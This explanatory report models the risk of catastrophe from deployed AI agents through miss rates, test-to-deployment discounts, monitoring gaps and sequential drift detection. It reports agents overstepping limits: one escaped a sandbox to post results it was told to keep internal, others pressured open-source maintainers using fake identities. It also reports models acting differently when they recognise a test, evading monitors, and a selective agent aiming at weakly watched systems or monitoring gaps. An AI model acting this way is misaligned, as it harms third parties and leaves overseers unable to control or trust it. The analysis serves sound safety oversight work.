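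Ezell and colleagues defended the method in 2010, arguing that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, whether they concern terrorists or reactors, and that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of risk. Ezell later objected that intelligence analysts estimating the chance of an attack already consider what terrorists know, and that Brown and Cox's toy examples didn't show that their own methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than they do.

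One of their examples shows how overall success rates can mislead a defender into strengthening the wrong defences. Past attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, because the attackers had sent their elite members almost entirely on type A attacks. Both groups of attackers were more likely to succeed with type B. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10% respectively. An AI company could make the same mistake if it compared miss rates between two systems without noticing that its most capable agents worked on only one of them.

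The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, and Ezell and colleagues could use such a model to estimate their probabilities. Brown and Cox reject estimating an attempt rate under one set of safeguards and assuming it stays the same under another.

This criticism applies only to agents that respond to safeguards. Some agents do harm through carelessness or by pursuing a narrow task too hard, and a fixed attempt rate may describe them well enough. Unlike intelligence analysts, an AI company can run the same agent thousands of times, vary the safeguards that the agent can see, and check whether its attempts shift towards the weaker ones. However, attempts may be too rare to reveal a pattern.

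### Three ways to include selectivity

The simplest way to include selectivity is to treat it as one more uncertain input. Suppose the company would stop at the first catch, and an analyst gives an 80% chance that the agent is unselective and a 20% chance that it uses the 25% threshold. The risk is then the weighted average of 1.1% and 10.4%, or about 3%. With equal weights it is 5.7%. The analyst gets a single probability to update with test results, but the weights may be little more than guesses. The analyst also can't use this method to predict how the agent would respond if the company changed its safeguards.

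A game-theoretic model predicts how the agent will respond to oversight. Suppose that an agent can attack system A, where 10% of uncaught attempts succeed, or system B, where 5% do. The company has enough reviewers to watch one system closely at any time. Overseers miss 2% of attempts on the closely watched system and 18% on the other, after the transfer discount. If the reviewers always watch A, the agent attacks B and has a 0.9% chance of success. If they divide their time equally and unpredictably, the agent attacks A and has a 1% chance. The company does best to choose at random, watching A about 71% of the time, which leaves the agent with a 0.67% chance whichever system it attacks.

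The model now calculates the agent's choice of target, as the National Research Council wanted. But it assumes that the agent wants to succeed, knows how the reviewers divide their time and can't tell which system they are watching at the moment. If the agent could tell, its chance of success would be 1.8% whenever they were watching B. A real deployment has many more than two systems, and the agent's goals may be unknown.

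The third treatment assumes that the agent makes the worst choice for the company. The council's review includes a model of this type, which the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes in three stages. The defender invests in protection, the attacker sees the investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then uses what it has already bought to limit the damage. A National Academies appendix on the model gives the aim as minimising the maximum risk. The review calls this "a very conservative model" and argues that good management requires it. If the attacker has other aims, the defender does better than the model predicts.

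In the invented deployment with stopping, the worst threshold is about 25%, which gives a worst-case figure of 10.4%. The analyst can calculate this without estimating how selective the agent is, but needs to know how the miss rate varies between opportunities, which an average over random attacks can't show. The National Academies recommend red teaming, in which people play the attackers, as a fairly cheap way to find overlooked weaknesses, but note that it doesn't directly settle how to divide money between defences. The worst-case calculation also assumes that the agent knows the safeguards perfectly. If the agent often misjudges them, the figure may be several times too high.

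Worst-case analysis can reveal improvements that hardly affect the average. About 14 of the 1,000 opportunities in the example have a miss rate above 20%. If the company found and closed them, the average miss rate in tests would fall only from 5% to 4.7%, and the standard risk figure from 9.5% to 8.9%. The worst-case figure would fall from about 10% to about 6%.

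## How far do test results carry over to real use?

The invented example uses a transfer discount of 2 to account for the difference between tests and real use, which doubles the miss rate from 5% to 10%. Because the risk formula multiplies its inputs, the same factor can cover an attempt rate that is higher in real use than in tests. Ten attempts with a 10% miss rate give the same expected number of missed attempts as twenty with a 5% miss rate. The discount can be below 1 if the tests were harsher than the deployment.

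If the company shuts the agent down the first time it catches an attempt, an error in the miss rate matters more than an error in the attempt rate. Doubling the attempt rate leaves the risk at about 1.1%, but doubling the miss rate again, from 10% to 20%, raises it to 2.4%.

### Where the gap comes from

| Difference | Tests are too reassuring if | Tests are too alarming if |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | real work includes situations the testers didn't think of, or failures that appear only in long-running use | testers chose unusually hard or tempting tasks |
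| Tools and permissions | the deployed agent can reach more | the test allows access that the deployment blocks |
| Recognising a test | the agent behaves better when it suspects a test | the agent takes risks because it thinks nothing is real |
| Constructed attacks | real attempts are subtler than staged ones | experts designed the staged attacks to beat the monitor, and real attempts are careless |
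| Strength of the tested agent | the deployed agent is newer or has better tools | the tested agent has its safeguards switched off |

The choice of task alone can reverse a comparison between two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which agents worked on extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a planted decoy. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents faced a hard problem with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of those runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra looks much safer than Sol in the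 decoy test but much less safe in AISI's, so no single discount could convert both results into a deployment rate.

The wording of the instructions also affects the attempt rate. The system card reports a lower figure for Astra in AISI's evaluation, 60 of 499 runs (12%). This fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly. A company that tested with the explicit instructions but deployed with the original ones would need to multiply its measured attempt rate by 30.

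AISI's results also show the danger of testing one model and deploying its successor. A company that tested GPT-5.5 would have found no attacks, and multiplying an attack rate of zero by any correction factor still gives zero.

A test can overstate the attack success rate in some ways and understate it in others. In December 2026, AISI reported that two versions of Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models an unintended head start. These conditions make the success rate higher than it would be in real use. But AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the models' results, and an attacker might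 have any of these.

Companies have few real attacks to compare with their staged ones. GovAI recommends that companies make staged attacks similar to hypothetical real ones, because otherwise the measured catch rates are not informative. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to. A miss rate from such a test would be too high for an agent that isn't trying to hide, but could be about right for one that is.

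### When the agent recognises the test

Suppose an agent recognises a share r of its test runs as tests. It makes attempts at rate a when it doesn't suspect a test and at rate b when it does. The test then measures

attempt rate in the test = (1 − r) × a + r × b

If the agent always behaves well when it suspects a test, b is zero, and the analyst can recover a by dividing the measured rate by 1 − r. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for OpenAI and found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Using these shares as r would give correction factors of 1.7 and 2.0, so test recognition alone could cancel the whole discount in the invented example. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

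The correction works only if the agent states its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge transcripts from standard tests, and it classified at least 98.9% of them as tests. But in the two groups of alignment tests, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in only 1.2% and 26.8% of runs. Those shares imply factors of 1.01 and 1.4, while 98.9% would imply a factor of about 90. The right factor depends on how often a model recognises a test without saying so and changes its behaviour as a result, which neither measurement captures.

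Testers can at least check whether a result is explained by a model recognising the test, when its reasoning shows that it did. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra might have behaved better because it recognised the test more often. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. The difference could still come from Astra recognising tests without showing it in its reasoning.

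A test can also overstate the risk if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If the model attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the test is much weaker evidence about real use. However, OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

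For example, suppose an agent makes an attempt in 12% of runs when it thinks the setting is fake and in 1% otherwise. If it recognises half of its test runs, its attempt rate in testing is 6.5%. If it also mistakes 5% of real opportunities for tests, its attempt rate in deployment is 1.55%. The test result should then be multiplied by about 0.24, whereas the usual assumption that agents behave better when they recognise a test would raise the estimate.

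### Ten runs in 122

In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into public open-source software and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

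Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% range of about 4% to 15%. If an analyst used 8.2% as the attempt rate in the invented deployment, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 9.5% to 56%. Attempt rates of 4% and 15% would give probabilities of 33% and 78%.

That would be a mistake, first because the 8.2% pools seven models with very different rates. Both of Sol's actions happened in a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs. That is 9 in 43 for Mythos 5, or 21%, and 1 in 35 for Sol, or 3%. The other five models had no such runs in a combined 44, so a different mix of models would have given a different overall rate.

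The runs weren't independent either. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials left by earlier ones. The 4% to 15% range is calculated as if the runs were independent, so it is too narrow even for a repeat of the same test.

AISI had also deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed several systems as out of scope but didn't explain how agents could and couldn't use the internet. These conditions probably made the rate higher than it would be in an ordinary deployment. They don't fully explain the behavior, because it also occurred in some runs where the agent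 had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

In other respects the test could be too reassuring. It consisted of one challenge, so it could reveal only the kinds of misbehaviour that challenge could prompt. An agent that would never attack an outside project might still falsify a safety experiment. A run is also not the same as one opportunity to do harm, because a single long hacking exercise may contain many.

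AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. The result is most useful for correcting a prior that gives a 90% chance that an agent can't do this at all, a belief that is no longer tenable for Mythos 5 and Sol.

### Forecasts checked against real use

A more direct way to measure the discount is to predict how often a model will misbehave, release it, and then count how often it does. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for models in the GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders measured how often the replacements contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and those rates were the forecasts. After the release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model for the same kinds of misbehaviour.

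The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one was exact. None of the overestimates was larger than a factor of 1.5, but five of the underestimates were larger than 2:

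| Misbehaviour | Forecast per 100,000 responses | Real rate | Real rate / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |

Across all 20 kinds, the median ratio of real rate to forecast is 1.2 and the mean is 2.4. Without the fake searches, the mean would be 1.5. An analyst who doesn't know whether the catastrophe will behave like the typical case or like the fake searches shouldn't adjust the forecast by the median, because the median doesn't reflect the size of the worst error.

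Williams and colleagues separated the error caused by changed prompts from the error caused by the test environment. They measured the first by having GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment as well as to older ones. They measured the second by comparing its responses to the newer conversations with its actual responses in deployment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and with a perfect environment the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was a difference between the software they used to generate responses and the production software, which they have since fixed. Better engineering may therefore shrink this part of the discount.

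The forecasts weren't clearly better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, and a statistical test showed no overall advantage. But they were closer in 8 of the 11 cases where behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases that matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model.

Outside assessors would need a larger discount. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, instead of recent private data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

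The study has three important gaps for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The main comparison used single responses in ordinary chats. But in a separate trial with internal coding agents, simulated and real misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 were "just about" within error bars, which is encouraging for longer tasks. The researchers also used the same graders before and after release, so both counts miss any misbehaviour the graders overlook. The ratios therefore show how well misbehaviour rates carry over, but not whether real attempts are harder to catch than staged ones.

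### Estimating a discount from past releases

The same study gives an example of converting test results into real rates, and shows how badly this can go with little data. OpenAI regularly tests its models on prompts that caused trouble for earlier ones. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues plotted three past models' test failure rates against their real rates, on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's real rate.

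For violent wrongdoing, the model that failed the test most often had the lowest real rate, so the line sloped downward, predicting fewer failures in use for models with more test failures. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no test failures, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 responses. The real rate was 11.4, about 16 times higher. Each line is based on only three points, so one odd result can change its slope a lot.

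A hierarchical model reduces this problem by treating the releases and the kinds of misbehaviour as related instead of fitting each one separately. For every past pair of forecast and outcome, it assumes that

log(real rate / forecast) = overall gap + deviation for the release + deviation for the behaviour

The statistical model uses all the data to estimate one overall gap between test results and real use, along with how much releases and behaviours each typically deviate from it. The less data an estimate is based on, the more strongly it is pulled towards the average. To predict the gap for a new AI model, the analyst adds a new, unknown deviation of each type to the overall gap, so the predicted range reflects how much past models varied.

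Forecasts and real rates for the nine kinds of disallowed content are available for three releases. On average (using geometric means), the real rate was 1.3 times the forecast for GPT-5.1, 1.4 times for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 times for GPT-5.4. These averages are so close partly by luck. Within a release, the ratios for individual kinds of content scatter around the average by a factor of about 1.8, so averages of nine would typically vary by a factor of about 1.2 even if the releases were all alike.

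Three releases are also too few to rule out a far larger gap in some others. If one release in five had such a gap, there would still be a 51% chance that three in a row looked normal. And all three were closely related and used in the same product.

With more variable results, a handful of past models is almost useless for predicting the next one. Suppose the correct discounts for three past models were 1, 2 and 4. The obvious estimate for the next model is 2, but if the logarithms of the discounts follow a bell curve, the 95% range is 0.06 to 63. Ten past models with the same spread would narrow the range to between 0.4 and 10, and thirty would narrow it to between 0.5 and 8.5. More data would hardly narrow it further, because the remaining width comes from real differences between models.

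In the invented deployment, where the discount can't exceed 20, the range from three models would put the probability of catastrophe between 0.3% and 63%, and the range from ten would put it between 2% and 40%. A company could collect ten models by including older releases, but the older the release, the less it would resemble the model the company wants to deploy.

### Choosing a discount by judgement

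Most analysts have no past pairs of test and real-use results for the behaviour they care about, so they have to choose a discount by judgement. Companies also make such adjustments without numbers. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" primarily because of AISI's result. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts, and it acknowledged that its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

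A company using judgement can take account of a single alarming incident in an unusual setting, which a hierarchical model fitted to routine releases could not use. But nobody outside the company can tell how large an adjustment it made, or check later whether the adjustment was large enough.

A sceptic might object that multiplying by a factor of 2 with no data behind it is worse than leaving the factor out, because it makes a guess look like a measurement. The usual reply is that leaving it out is also a guess, though a less visible one, because it sets the factor to 1 and so assumes that test results carry over exactly.

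The reply is right as far as it goes, but it doesn't justify choosing 2 over 5. The choice makes a large difference in the invented deployment:

| Transfer discount | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 20 | 63% |

The discount could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5, so writing "9.5%" is false precision. "Between 5% and 22%, depending on how well the tests carry over" is more honest and uses the same information.

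Even with a range, an analyst who is free to choose the discount can choose it to get the answer she wants. If the limit were 5%, the deployment would pass with a discount of 1 and fail with a discount of 2. The company can guard against this by publishing the discount, and the reasons for it, before anyone calculates the risk. After release, it can compare the predicted rates of common misbehaviour with the real ones, as OpenAI did. The range chosen by judgement can serve as the prior in a hierarchical model, and each release that the company checks this way will update it.

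## What if the rates change during the deployment?

The calculations so far hold every rate fixed for the whole year. In practice, the company may replace the model, widen the agent's access or lose part of its monitoring along the way. Analysts allow for this by replacing the fixed rate with a hazard, h(t), the expected number of catastrophes per unit of time at moment t. Adding up the hazard from the start of the deployment to its end, at time T, gives the cumulative hazard, which takes the place of the expected count:

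cumulative hazard = ∫ h(t) dt, from 0 to T

probability = 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard)

Suppose the expected count of catastrophes is 0.01 in the first quarter of the year. If it stays the same each quarter, the year's total is 0.04 and the probability of catastrophe is 3.9%. If it doubles every quarter, the total is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.15 and the probability is 13.9%. A second year of doubling would bring the two-year total to 2.55 and the probability to 92%.

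If the rate doubles every quarter, each quarter carries more risk than all the earlier ones together, so a clean record is weaker evidence of future safety than it would be at a constant rate. For an observer with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 75% chance of a clean fourth quarter after three clean ones at a constant rate. If the observer knows the rate is doubling, the first three quarters count as 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units of exposure and the fourth as 8, so the chance falls to 7/(7 + 8), or 47%.

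### What moves the inputs

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Model update | Attempt rate rises or falls; attack success rate may rise |
| New permissions | More opportunities |
| Growing use | More opportunities, and a higher miss rate if the number of reviewers stays the same |
| Accumulated memory and context | Attempt rate rises if the agent loses track of its instructions |
| Reviewer fatigue | Miss rate rises as reviewers get used to false alarms |
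| Gap in monitoring | Miss rate is 100% for as long as the gap lasts |
| Repairs | Miss rate, attempt rate or number of opportunities falls |

Growing use can raise the risk more than proportionally, because human review doesn't automatically grow with it. At Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, researchers review around 50 agent transcripts a week by hand. Suppose the invented company's use doubles, and its reviewers can now read only half of what the monitor sends them in time to stop an attempt. If every catch depends on a reviewer, the catch rate falls from 90% to 45%. Attempts double from 10 to 20 a year and the miss rate rises from 10% to 55%, so the expected count rises elevenfold, from 0.1 to 1.1, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 67%.

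A model update can change several rates at once. Help Net Security reported that the share of AISI's simulated runs with a completed attack on outside software rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 29.2% with GPT-6 Astra. If the invented company switched models halfway through the year and its attempt rate rose by the same factor, the probability of catastrophe would be 25%. OpenAI's simulated coding tasks showed the opposite trend overall, but flags for searching for credentials still became more frequent, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The company would therefore need a new estimate for the specific behaviour that could cause its catastrophe.

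Repairs lower only the risk still to come. In the example with doubling, a repair that halves the hazard from the second quarter onwards cuts the year's total from 15% to 8%. The same repair at the start of the fourth quarter cuts it only to 11%. Companies do make such repairs. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

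### One unmonitored month

If overseers miss 5% of attempts for eleven months and the monitoring is off for the twelfth, the average miss rate for the year is

(11 × 5% + 100%) / 12 ≈ 13%

That one month accounts for nearly two-thirds of the year's misses.

The transfer discount has to be applied to each month's miss rate before averaging, because overseers can't miss more than 100% of attempts. With a discount of 2, the miss rate is 10% for eleven months and 100% for the unwatched month, an average of 17.5%. The probability of catastrophe in the invented year rises from 9.5% to 16%. Doubling the 13% average instead would give 26%, which wrongly counts the unwatched month's miss rate as 200%.

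Better monitoring in the other eleven months can hardly compensate, because overseers would have to miss less than 2% of attempts in those months to bring the average back to 10%. A gap also increases misses proportionally more when the monitor is better. If a monitor normally misses 1% of attempts, even four days offline roughly doubles the number it misses in a year.

These averages assume that the agent spreads its attempts evenly over the year. An agent that could tell when the monitors were off could save its attempts for the gap. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of what its monitoring leaves out. The timing of the gap also matters if the company would shut the agent down the first time it was caught. A gap in the first month would then raise the year's risk from 1.1% to 9%, while one in the last month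 would add almost nothing, because overseers would almost certainly have caught the agent by then.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a much longer gap in August 2026. The company uses classifiers, which are automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models this way and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped a dangerous applicant. Any attempts would have come from people rather than agents, but a gap affects the miss rate the same way in both cases.

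A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and their logging. This helps explain how a gap can last so long, because a filter that isn't running raises no alarms, just like a working filter that has nothing to block.

Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

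That is fairly reassuring about this gap, as long as the model recognised the dangerous conversations, because staff didn't read the ones it passed over. It is less reassuring about Anthropic's other safeguards, because the company concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, and has since corrected its rating for that month from "very low" to "low".

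An analyst can include unknown gaps in the calculation by giving them a probability. In the invented deployment, an eleven-month gap would raise the probability of catastrophe from 9.5% to 60%. If the analyst puts the chance of such a gap at one in five, the overall probability of catastrophe is about 20%. The one in five is a guess, but leaving the gap out means assuming its chance is zero.

The Next Web describes a second incident on the same platforms, in which contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One model, Mythos Preview, was exposed for roughly two weeks without the blocking filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Earlier detection could have prevented most of the exposure, while a faster response would have made almost no difference.

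A company can find gaps sooner by regularly sending staged attempts through every route its monitors should cover. If it sends one a day and nobody receives an alert, it should know within about a day that something is wrong. But this works only for routes on the company's list, and Anthropic's feedback platforms weren't on the list of risks in its February report.

### OpenAI's long-running model

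The hazard can also change within a single run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught, and the company paused access to it.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to prevent outside access, blocked the submission, and the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. OpenAI quickly closed the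 public submission, but other participants had already copied the method.

A test that stopped the same run after half an hour would have recorded no escape, and a rate of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. AISI has found a related problem with tests of ability, in which raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes the measured result.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Long runs let the model get around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone, so a monitor that judged one action at a time might have missed the attempt.

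OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions. It also added a monitor that follows each run from start to finish and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and on 20 July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

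The replays are good evidence that OpenAI reduced the failures it knew about, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because the company designed the tests around the old ones. AISI, as quoted by Help Net Security, calls detecting failures that earlier models never showed "an urgent and open technical question".

The miss rate could also drift after the repair. Users decide whether to continue a run that the monitor has paused, and after enough false alarms they may start approving almost everything. OpenAI is adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often, while aiming to keep the safeguards as strong as before. The change could reduce fatigue, but it could also let more real attempts through.

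### Estimating again without fooling oneself

The simplest way to handle changing rates is to re-estimate them at intervals. In February 2026, Anthropic expected to publish new risk reports every three to six months. The report it published on 14 August covered the period up to 15 July. If the hazard doubled every three months, it would be 26% higher on the day of publication than on 15 July, and about five times as high by the time a new report appeared six months later.

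More frequent estimates have less data behind them. Suppose the invented company stages 50 attacks a month and its overseers normally miss 5%, or 2.5 on average. If they miss five in one month, the miss rate may have doubled, but there is a 10% chance of five or more misses even if nothing has changed. Pooling the whole year's 600 attacks would reduce the effect of chance, but it would also hide a recent change. A doubling in the last month would add only two or three misses to the usual 30.

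Repeated checks also produce false alarms. A monthly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 46% chance of raising at least one in a year, if the months are independent. Rechecking the same data set as it grows also increases the error rate, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance.

Statisticians solve this with a confidence sequence, a range that they recalculate after every result. They make each range wide enough that there is a 95% chance that all of them, however long the series continues, contain the true value. The company can then look at the results whenever it likes and stop whenever it likes. For a test without failures, one simple version replaces the equation behind the rule of three with

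(1 − p)^n = 0.05 / (n + 1)

After 300 clean runs, this gives an upper limit of 2.9% instead of 1%. The limit is wider because it allows the runs to stop at any time.

### Testing for a harmful shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences to detect when a deployed model has become worse. They don't want an alarm for every change. An agent may get new kinds of tasks, for example, without becoming any harder to oversee. Their method measures a loss that the user chooses, such as the share of errors, and works as follows:

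1. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average loss in the original tests.
2. After each new result in deployment, update a lower confidence limit for the average loss there.
3. Raise the alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

If the true loss never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, even with continuous monitoring. The loss must have a maximum, but the method makes no assumption about how the data drift.

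In the invented company, overseers missed 10 of 200 staged attacks, which gives an upper limit of 9% on the miss rate. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the lower limit on the miss rate for new attacks passes 14%. If the true miss rate jumps to 30%, a simple confidence sequence would typically need about 70 new staged attacks to detect the change, or six weeks at 50 a month. If it rises to 20%, detection would take about 500 attacks, or ten months. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that its method's expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase. If the miss rate only doubles to 10%, the expected count also doubles, but the test will probably never raise an alarm because 10% is below the 14% threshold.

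When the data drift, the method tracks the average loss since monitoring began, so a long run of low losses can hide a sudden change. Suppose the miss rate is 5% over 1,000 staged attacks and then jumps to 30%. It would take more than 560 further attacks to bring the average above 14%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses a running average, so it has the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one solution, which is to start a new test at every point in time and raise the alarm as soon as any test detects a change. Designers then have to balance the average time to a false alarm against the average delay in detecting a real change.

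All these tests require the true outcome in at least some cases, even if it is learned late. Testers know which attacks they staged, but nobody knows about real attempts that overseers missed. The company can therefore detect that its overseers have become worse at catching staged attacks, but not that real attempts have become subtler.

### Risk estimates that expire

A safety case holds only "within a particular training or deployment context", in AISI's words. If the company changes the model, its permissions or its monitoring, the old argument may no longer apply. The safety case can include an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner, such as a new model, access to a new system, use above a stated volume or a monitoring outage of more than a day.

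A company can use the cumulative hazard to decide when its safety case should expire. Suppose it allows itself a total expected count of 5%. At a constant 1% per quarter, the safety case would last 15 months. If the expected count starts at 1% per quarter and doubles every quarter, the safety case would last seven and a half months, because the first two quarters use up 3% and half of the third uses up the remaining 2%.

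In December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The advice came after two versions of Astra took over the simulated company network in AISI's test. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt.

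An NCSC official cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, Help Net Security reports. But an attack success rate based on Sol would have been close to zero for this network, and the next generation of models made that estimate useless. A safety case that expired only on a calendar date could have stayed in force through that change, unlike one that expired with each new model.

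### Changes too rare to detect

Statistical monitoring works poorly when failures are very rare. Suppose a failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 runs to 1 in 1,000. Even if both rates are known in advance, a test that is certain to detect the change eventually, and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes about 2,100 runs on average to detect it. By then, about two failures will have occurred.

Two failures are far too many when each one is a catastrophe. If the invented company's risk per task rose from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, the same test would need about 2.1 million tasks, or just over two years of work, and about two catastrophes would be expected in that time. There would also be a 37% chance of no catastrophe in the first year at the higher risk, in which case the record of outcomes would not show that the risk had risen tenfold.

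The company therefore has to monitor more common events, such as staged attacks that go undetected and milder misbehaviour. The rates of these events are useful only if they change along with the risk of catastrophe. For example, a company that switched from Sol to Astra and counted only serious flags in coding tasks would have missed the rise in attacks on outside software.

Some changes can be identified without a statistical test. A company can record each new model, new permission and known monitoring outage on the day it happens, then recalculate the risk without waiting for a failure.

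## How are uncertain inputs combined into one probability?

The invented company's 9.5% comes from five best guesses, each of which could be wrong. Changing one input at a time shows how much that input matters, but an analyst has to vary all five together to see how uncertain the whole figure is. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing a random value for each input each time.

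### Drawing the inputs at random

Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that each input's true value lies between a third of the best guess and three times the best guess, a 5% chance that it is lower, and a 5% chance that it is higher. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fits this belief because it makes the best guess as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

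| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 1,000 | 333 to 3,000 |
| Attempt rate | 1% | 0.33% to 3% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 1.7% to 15% |
| Transfer discount | 2 | 0.67 to 6 |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 3.3% to 30% |

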